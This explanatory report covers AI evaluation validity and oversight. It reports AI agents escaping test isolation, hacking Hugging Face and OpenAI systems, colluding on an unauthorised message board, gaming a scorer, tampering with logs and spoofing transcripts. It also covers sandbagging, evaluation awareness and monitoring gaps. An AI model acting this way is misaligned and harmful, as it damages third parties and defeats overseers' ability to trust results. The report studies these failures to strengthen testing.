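For safety, testers isolate an agent during a hacking evaluation, but the isolation also determines what the score means. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards. The agents got past controls meant to keep them off the internet, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of the hosting site Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an unreleased research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

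*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what two people from METR and one from Redwood Research learned from a total of six days at OpenAI. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), the investigators found that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face, which early accounts had blamed on one or two. Around 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised.

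The agents seem to have mainly targeted the test itself, a hacking evaluation called ExploitGym. In a post summarising the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) says that within four hours the agents had developed a cheat that worked across ExploitGym. They then spent days trying to make the scorer accept cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the investigators inferred that the agents were trying to learn how the scorer worked.

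Storing a test's answers elsewhere is enough if agents are looking only for answers. But if they are trying to learn how the test is scored, anything that affects the score becomes a target, including the scoring program and the records it reads. Testers therefore need to keep the scorer and the logs on systems that the tested agents can't reach, and to check that a run scored as a success contains the required work.

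The message board also made the usual statistics unreliable. Testers put agents in separate environments partly so that each run is an independent measurement. If one agent discovers a cheat and the others copy it, their results are correlated, and in the extreme case 1,200 runs provide no more information than one. Prompts written from the same template also produce correlated results.

A score obtained this way can't show how well an isolated agent hacks, but the break-in is direct evidence that these agents, working together, could get into a real organisation's systems.

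Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, which OpenAI staff traced to agents using an improvised message board. The staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. Apart from any security risk, the alert also meant that the agents were no longer working separately. Testers can avoid making this judgement under pressure by deciding before a run which breaches will end it and which will void its results.

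During Anthropic's hacking exercises, Claude models broke into real systems without having to get past any barrier, because the test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. The models saw signs of both simulation and reality, so their conduct doesn't show how they would treat a target they knew was real or one they knew was fake. Testers can easily catch this kind of mistake by running an ordinary script that tries to reach an outside address from within the test environment before any model enters it.

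### What a few cases can establish

A single well-documented case can refute a general claim. After July 2026, for example, nobody can assume that agents in separate environments will produce independent results. Testers can also learn from a case how a failure arises and what to look for. The BrowseComp incident, for instance, is a reason to check search histories for the name of the benchmark.

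Case reports can't show how common a failure is, because people publish a case only if someone notices the problem and is willing and permitted to describe it. For example, METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to review and approve the report. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. Most of the cases here involve OpenAI or Anthropic, perhaps only because these companies look harder for such failures or disclose more of them.

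Even a count from a complete set of runs may miss cases and may not apply to other models or set-ups. The 11 flagged questions, 0.9% of BrowseComp, come from one model in one set-up and include only the cases Anthropic's detection system found. METR also suspects that the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often a model cheats, so the same model could have a different rate on another team's tasks.

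Finding the cause of misbehaviour takes longer than describing what happened. After the Hugging Face incident, METR called for independent investigations into why agents misbehave. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, such an investigation would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months. Without an investigation, a developer might close the message board but leave in place whatever led the agents to try to deceive the scorer.

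Researchers can turn a case into a test that measures how often a behavior occurs. Anthropic did this when it later built its own hacking exercise, which contained some signs that it was a simulation and others that it was real. The rate of harmful actions it found applies only to that exercise and doesn't measure how often a model will meet such a situation in real use.

### Reading the transcripts

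In the METR and BrowseComp cases, the testers corrected or questioned the score after someone examined what the model did. OpenAI recommends that evaluators review samples for cheating and similar problems every time they run an assessment. A score can't reveal these problems, because a successful cheat and an honest solution both count as a pass.

A time-horizon evaluation involves about 1,000 runs, which would take about a day if nothing broke. Language models, keyword searches and people flag suspicious runs, and several human reviewers then check each flagged run. With repairs and restarts, the whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks. Reading all 1,000 transcripts would take 500 hours at half an hour each.

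Reading a small random sample of transcripts takes less work but can easily miss rare cheating. If 11 of 1,266 transcripts contain cheating, a random sample of 100 has about a 40% chance of including none of them. Testers therefore usually have a model screen every transcript. For Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, Anthropic blocked known sources of answers and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 read every transcript from the version with web access. Staff then checked each case the model flagged. A later version of the screening found three more cases of cheating, which lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score from 53.1% to 53.0%.

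The correction is tiny, but it shows that the first screening missed some cases, and the second may have missed others. People who read only the flagged transcripts never see the misses. To estimate the screening's sensitivity, testers could also read a random sample of unflagged transcripts, or insert known examples of cheating and count how many the screening flags.

Reviewers also have to agree on what counts as cheating. If a task says only "make the tests pass", one reviewer may consider reading the test files resourceful while another considers it forbidden. Such decisions can halve a published estimate, so it makes sense to write the rules first and have two people judge each doubtful run without knowing how their verdict will affect the score.

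A model that retrieves an answer key leaves a record of searches and page visits, which reviewers can follow even if the model writes down no reasoning. This helped with BrowseComp, where Anthropic ran the single agent with extended reasoning switched off. But a model may also simply give an answer it remembers from training, or deliberately underperform in a way that looks like a real failure. To detect these problems, reviewers depend on the model's written reasoning, if they are allowed to see it. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR access to the raw reasoning.

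The transcript of an evaluation run may also be false. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined after the Hugging Face incident were spoofed. A reviewer who trusted the spoofed transcripts would have judged a fabricated account of the run. Testers can guard against this by comparing transcripts with separately stored network and file records.

METR found it partly reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and concealment of misbehaviour were fairly overt, and that OpenAI's monitoring caught incidents inside the company. METR took this as a sign that OpenAI would also detect more serious tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. It also credited OpenAI for not training models against their written reasoning, which could teach them to hide their intentions.

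This inference is reasonable for misconduct that is equally open, but it barely applies to a model that hides its aims well. It also assumes that people will act on what the monitoring shows. The alert that failed to stop OpenAI's hacking evaluation came on 27 June, a day after METR published its report.

METR says it could become more worried if later models showed much less misbehavior, because they might have learned to evade detection. It considers it impossible to determine in a traditional pre-release evaluation whether such a model has improved or is hiding its misbehavior, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

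## How official bodies and developers accept a method

The company that wants to release an AI model usually decides which tests to trust, and most official guidance is voluntary. In chemical safety, by contrast, regulators decide when a new test is good enough to use, following a procedure about twenty years old.

### How toxicologists replace an animal test

Regulators have traditionally judged whether a chemical damages the eye by testing it on rabbits. A laboratory that wants to use human cells instead has to convince them that results from cells are at least as good a basis for a decision. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, set out the international procedure for this in its 2005 *Guidance Document on the Validation and International Acceptance* (GD 34). It wrote the document's principles for biological tests but noted that they might apply to other kinds.

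In the United States, 17 federal agencies belong to a committee called ICCVAM, which evaluates alternatives to animal tests. ICCVAM's *Validation, Qualification, and Regulatory Acceptance of New Approach Methodologies* (2024) advises developers on how to build confidence in a method. The advice is not binding, and each agency decides what to accept under its own laws.

A developer begins by stating the context of use, meaning what the method is for and which decision it will inform. A cell test good enough to flag chemicals for further study may be too crude for setting a safe dose. An agency may therefore accept a method for one purpose and reject it for another, and another country may reject it for both. ICCVAM advises developers to meet the agency before running validation studies, to avoid spending years on the wrong question.

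The developer also has to explain why the test should track the harm. For skin allergies, toxicologists know the series of biological events between contact with a chemical and a reaction, so they can say which event a test measures. A test that merely correlates with the harm is harder to trust, and regulators may limit its use to the kinds of chemical on which the developer tried it.

ICCVAM distinguishes four uses for reference chemicals, whose effects are already known. The last column of the table gives rough counterparts in AI evaluation, which ICCVAM does not discuss.

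| Reference chemicals | What they check | A counterpart for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Positive controls | Whether the test is working properly today | A known breach that the scorer should always flag |
| Proficiency compounds | Whether a new laboratory can run an accepted method | Stored models with agreed results for a new team to reproduce |
| Performance compounds | Whether a modified method works as well as the accepted one | Faulty and sound models that go through both the old audit and the new one |
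| Biological endpoint reference compounds | Whether the method tracks the real harm | Models whose behaviour in real use is known |

The set must include harmless chemicals as well as harmful ones, but harmless ones are harder to find because scientists tend to publish positive results. Good evidence about people is also scarce, since toxicology is meant to prevent human exposure. AI evaluators have the same difficulty with catastrophic failures, which they hope never to observe.

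Developers usually compare the new method with the animal test as well. GD 34 requires data at least as useful as those from existing methods. But animal tests don't always give the same result when laboratories repeat them, and a rabbit's eye differs from a human one, so even a perfect replacement would sometimes give a different result from the rabbit test. ICCVAM therefore wants regulators to consider that the new method may be better, and to skip the comparison where it makes no sense.

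Several laboratories may then repeat the test. This often reveals instructions that people read differently, or a step that works when a robot does it but fails when a person does it by hand. ICCVAM doesn't consider this repetition necessary for every method, but it wants independent reviewers to examine all parts of the validation.

Finally, a regulator decides whether to accept the method. For chemical safety, the OECD can adopt a method as a Test Guideline, and it says there are more than 160 of these. Under the OECD members' decision on the Mutual Acceptance of Data, a member country has to accept safety data from another member if the laboratory followed the guideline and the OECD's rules of good laboratory practice. A company can then test a chemical once instead of once per country.

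Acceptance takes time. Projects typically stay on the OECD guideline programme's workplan for one to three years, according to the newsletter of ICAPO (2026), a group that represents animal-protection organisations at the OECD. ICCVAM says that validation under the older guidance has been slow and expensive in practice, and it rejects the idea that completing a fixed process makes a method permanently "validated". The validation procedure also becomes outdated. ESTIV's *Update to OECD Guidance Document 34 on the validation of methods*, a conference programme from a European toxicology society, describes a revision that draws on 20 years of experience. The revision was under way by September 2024, when an American official reported on it in *Updates to OECD Guidance Document 34 on Validation* (Kovatch, 2024).

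### What AI evaluation has and lacks

AI evaluators have started on most of these steps. They increasingly state the claim that a test is meant to support. They have models with planted faults as reference cases, but few sound models to go with them. Government institutes have run joint tests, but these tests do not measure how closely laboratories agree.

The explanation of why a test should track the harm is much weaker for AI evaluations than for toxicology. Toxicologists know far more about how skin allergies develop than anyone knows about how a model comes to deceive its users. An audit that works on today's models is therefore like a cell test that merely correlates with harm, and testers should be cautious about using it on a new kind of model.

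The reference cases for AI audits also go out of date. Lye will always burn skin, so laboratories can keep using it as a reference chemical. But a set of faulty models built from Llama 3.3 may be a poor guide to whether an audit would catch a fault in a frontier model two years later. GD 34 also offers no help with evaluation awareness, because the problem doesn't arise with chemicals.

The largest gap is at the end of the procedure, because none of the official AI documents described below creates a body that accepts or rejects a method for a stated use. A team with a new audit for deception can publish it, and developers can choose whether to adopt it, whereas a toxicologist with a new eye test knows which agency to ask and what its acceptance would permit.

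### Draft guidance from NIST

NIST announced the first of its two published drafts, NIST AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* on 30 January 2026 and asked for comments by 31 March. The draft covers benchmarks that software can score without a person. NIST recommends that evaluators define their objective, choose suitable benchmarks, run them carefully, then analyse and report the results. The practices are voluntary, and NIST calls them preliminary. An international network of government institutes was still citing the January draft when it issued its own guidance in July.

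The comments on NIST's draft guidance on automated benchmark evaluations show that it leaves much unresolved. Researchers at Princeton urged NIST to treat reliability as a separate objective instead of concentrating on a model's capability. Eighteen civil-society groups, including the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), objected that careful testers can still overlook the harm that matters. In NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the groups call for tests of AI systems in fields such as housing and lending to check explicitly for discrimination.

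NFHA had tried the guidance by testing whether language models steer home buyers towards different areas according to race. People who read the raw data found invented content and faulty prompts that the automated scoring had missed. The group also found that a pipeline can break if a company withdraws the model that does the scoring. A toxicologist would have a similar problem if the only supplier of a cell line closed, but AI companies routinely withdraw models.

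The second draft, NIST AI 200-2, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), is much broader. NIST opened it for comment from 7 August to 6 October. An organisation follows four stages to design its own assessment, which consists of "events" that test the system and "tools" that collect data about the qualities the organisation cares about. It can use as much of the framework as it likes. This flexibility suits a hospital and a bank that need to test different things. But two developers could both follow the framework and get results that can't be compared, so it does little to settle whether a particular test is any good. NIST's separate report on statistical models, AI 800-3, covers only how to analyse scores.

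### Tests whose questions stay secret

NIST's Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE) programme tests models on hidden data. Researchers can contribute datasets, which NIST uses to test leading models, and developers can submit models to be tested on the whole collection. PYMNTS reports that the first tests cover models that handle images as well as text, in quantum science, genomics and video for public safety. Early results will therefore provide little evidence about whether a model deceives people or could help an attacker.

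AITE gives developers a common measurement, but participation is voluntary, and a good result doesn't qualify a model for anything or amount to a government endorsement. NIST also warns that with so few datasets, nobody should assume that a score predicts performance in other uses. Companies often claim more than this for a benchmark score.

Other organisations are trying similar arrangements. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the benchmark group MLCommons runs its AILuminate tests privately and keeps reserve prompts to replace those in use. Researchers at Google DeepMind describe a set-up where Google can't see an outside evaluator's prompts, and expect this to matter most for cybersecurity and for tests by governments. The obstacle now seems less technical, since the secure computation in one confidential biosecurity test took just over a minute.

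### The international network's advice

*Best Practice*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives the most detailed official instructions. The network, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has ten members, including the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan and Kenya. The guidance is for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests, and it is not binding.

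Before they trust a benchmark, evaluators should define what they want to measure, say what they have left out, and read some of the questions themselves. If a language model does the scoring, they should compare its scores with human scores on a representative sample. They should keep full logs and report how uncertain the results are. If their results differ a lot from the developer's, they should investigate, because a hosting company may be running a degraded copy of the model.

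According to the network, one of the most common mistakes in elicitation is adjusting prompts on the same questions that produce the final score. Evaluators are instructed instead to explore the model's behaviour on two to five questions, adjust prompts and settings on 70–80% of them, and keep the remaining 20–30% unseen for the final test.

Holding back some questions for the end removes a source of false results but makes the score less precise. Suppose a safety benchmark has 200 questions and the evaluator holds back 50. If the model passes all 50, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 6%, compared with 1.5% if it had passed all 200. The network says that its percentages are only a starting point and that the absolute number of questions matters more. For a test of rare failures, evaluators should probably tune on far fewer than 150 questions.

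The network also recommends that evaluators report when a model says it suspects a test, and discuss how this affects the result. It leaves open the research question of how to measure evaluation awareness that a model doesn't mention.

The guidance does not cover tests of agents, safeguards or propensity, trials with human users, or open-world evaluations. It also does not cover how to build a test or interpret the result. Much of it would still help someone running the restriction test from the start of this report, but that test measures what an agent tends to do, so it is excluded both as a test of an agent and as a test of propensity.

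### The European code

The European Union comes closest to a binding requirement. The EU AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic risks. Developers can show that they comply by signing the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, or by other means.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that an appendix to the code requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the result reflects the model and not a fault in the procedure. A test lacks internal validity if, for example, an agent fails a hacking task because the target server was down.

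All three are the right properties to require, but external validity is hard to demonstrate. A developer could submit a realism score from one judge model, a comparison with old conversations or a reasoned argument. Regulators will have to decide which of these is enough, and their decisions will shape testing more than the wording of the code will.

The code is more specific about time. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes its statement that at least 20 business days are appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a separate standard for outside evaluations, gives the same figure for substantially new systems. Apollo Research had three calendar days with GPT-6 Astra, and it gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the necessary experiments would have taken too long. Twenty business days is a large improvement,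 but it is still very short compared with the one to three years an OECD project takes.

### What OpenAI expects from outside evaluators

Developers decide who gets early access to a model, so their guidance can affect practice as much as a government's. In its May 2026 playbook, OpenAI asks evaluators to say which of three kinds of claim they want to support, because each kind needs a different harness.

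| Claim | Harness | What to report besides the score |
|---|---|---|
| The system can do this kind of task | The strongest set-up that a capable user could reasonably have | Why the set-up is a fair stand-in for such a user, and the tokens, time and money spent |
| System A does better than system B | The same harness for both, or a fixed set chosen in advance | The shared tasks, tools, scoring and budget, with known limitations |
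| The safeguards withstand this attack | The strongest credible attack for the assumed attacker | The safeguards' settings, the attack strategy and the effort allowed |

Reports should also describe the tasks and the exact system tested, and explain how the evaluators looked for reward hacking, refusals, contamination, broken tasks, sandbagging and evaluation awareness. If the evaluators confirm any cases, the report should include how these changed the score. Since GPT-5, OpenAI has let METR and Apollo read its models' reasoning, which helps with some of these checks.

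An evaluator following this advice would have to choose a row for the 12% score on hacking questions. Short questions without tools can support a comparison between two models, but not a claim about the most a model could do for a capable attacker. A reader of the report would see this limit at once.

The list of checks is the weak point because OpenAI doesn't ask evaluators to show that each check can detect the problem it is meant to detect. In toxicology, the developer of a method would have to try it on known cases first. OpenAI could likewise ask evaluators to report how many planted examples of cheating their reviewers caught.

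### Relying on several kinds of evidence

No single method is good enough, so developers combine several. In December 2026, OpenAI described three: fixed tests for known faults, observation of models during training and real work, and auditor agents that search for new ways to make a model misbehave. The fixed tests for GPT-6.2 cover agents that get round restrictions, mislead users, take destructive actions, or carry out unauthorised requests from other agents. During training, OpenAI counts signs of misalignment from step to step and uses the counts to help decide whether to continue, change or pause a run.

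The results of one method can also inform another. When an auditor agent finds a fault that no fixed test covers, OpenAI checks the finding and builds a test for comparing later models. It also checks whether its safeguards would have caught the misbehaviour that auditors provoke. Deployment simulation, which replays real conversations, fits between the fixed tests and observation.

OpenAI argues that the three methods together give stronger evidence than any one alone. The size of the gain depends on whether they miss the same faults. Suppose each method misses 30% of serious faults. If the misses are independent, all three methods miss 2.7% of the faults (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). Now suppose one fault in ten appears only when the model has strong evidence that it is unobserved, and all three methods miss every such fault. If each method still misses 30% overall and the other misses are independent,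 the share that all three miss rises to about 11%.

OpenAI acknowledges that evaluation awareness can affect both its fixed tests and its simulations. An agent that expects monitoring may also behave well in observed work. All three methods therefore share the weakness that matters most when evaluating a deceptive model, and adding a fourth method with the same weakness would help little.

Anthropic also relies on parallel lines of argument, so that its case can still hold if one fails. In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, for example, the audit missed the planted habit of inserting bugs, but Anthropic could still point to the monitors that caught the bugs in use, the training monitors that flagged the data behind them, and the fact that its staff didn't work in the way that triggered the habit. The first two arguments concern detection and the third depends on how staff work, so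 they are unlikely to fail for the same reason. But the third fails as soon as staff change how they work. A company that argues this way needs to record which facts each argument depends on and recheck the argument when one of those facts changes.

Both companies use their own employees to assemble the evidence and to judge whether it is enough. Independent review is supposed to correct for this.

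### Assessors inside the company

Outside testers have mostly worked on a finished or nearly finished model, often for days. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to bring in independent evaluators with employee-level access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying the work also supports its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls.

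The blog thezvi sets out the terms.

| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with two published reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including what existing tests missed | Sets its own priorities within that one run |
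| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Six weeks, with no public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish some findings |

Transluce's pilot with OpenAI is the closest thing in AI to an independent review of a method. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce staff will examine how well OpenAI's evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. The two organizations also plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would cover how evaluation results affect decisions to release a model.

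Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it inside OpenAI, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The last claim supports the two before it, because a clean record in tests and internal use proves little if a model can plan subversion without leaving a trace. It would make sense for Apollo to settle that claim first.

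Critics object mainly to limits on access. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. Apollo's staff can talk freely only to people OpenAI has approved, and if anyone else approaches them, Apollo's staff must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

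Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, so it isn't a neutral observer, but Apollo disclosed these limits in its own announcement. OpenAI also concedes that METR's assessment is narrower than the one METR proposed in October. In that proposal, METR asked for roughly the same access to code and infrastructure that an employee studying the same question would have.

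These limits affect what the assessors can conclude about an evaluation. Test reports describe the runs that a company kept, but messages between staff might show that a team discarded a worrying run as a bug, or that nobody followed up when someone doubted a grader. In June, OpenAI staff decided that an alert about agents using an improvised message board was no reason to stop a test. An assessor who reads only approved documents may never learn of such a decision. Mowshowitz makes the related point on thezvi that none of the four is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

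Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed argue that the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants. They may hold a grievance, but they know how OpenAI deals with outsiders. One, Mikita Balesni, says that in his last week he watched external auditors negotiate for small improvements in access that Altman had already promised.

OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. The company also gives them checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring records, far more than outside testers usually see.

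OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from what it publishes, but not because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a removal weakens its case. Apollo may publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, although Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. These terms are a real improvement on those for METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, when OpenAI could legally have blocked some conclusions. Transluce's terms are weaker than Apollo's, since the models that a company uses only internally may be its most capable.

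### Whether to set standards now

OpenAI's reply shows that without a rule on whom assessors may interview or what they may publish, each assessor has to negotiate with a company that can refuse. A common minimum standard would help even if nobody knew which tests were best. The auditing organisation AVERI has proposed something similar. MINT Research reports that AVERI's framework, which has 47 co-authors, defines four levels of assurance. Such levels would let a reader tell a brief inspection from a continuous one without studying the contract.

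Making specific tests official is riskier. OpenAI released four versions of its ChatGPT reasoning model between August 2025 and March 2026. If a regulator had begun a two-year review of a particular audit in August 2025, the audit would have become official long after models had changed and perhaps learned to recognise it. If a law had required developers to report their scores on SWE-bench Verified, they would have had to keep reporting them after OpenAI, which created the benchmark, stopped trusting the scores.

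Waiting is also risky, because companies keep releasing models on whatever evidence they choose. The toxicologists' experience suggests standardising the proof that a method works without prescribing the method itself. A regulator could require auditors to report the sensitivity and false-alarm rate of any audit for deception, measured on a recent set of faulty and sound models, including some the auditors had never seen. Approval could lapse when the developer releases a new generation of models or changes the auditing agent.

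Under ICCVAM's scheme, a laboratory that modifies an accepted test can run it on the scheme's performance compounds and compare the results with the original test's, without repeating years of work. An AI auditor that changes its software could renew acceptance in a similar way by running the new version on a stored set of models, probably within days. Comparing the results would show whether the new audit is worse than the old one. The stored models would become unrepresentative as the technology changed, so somebody would have to keep adding newer ones with faults that current auditors don't already know how to find.
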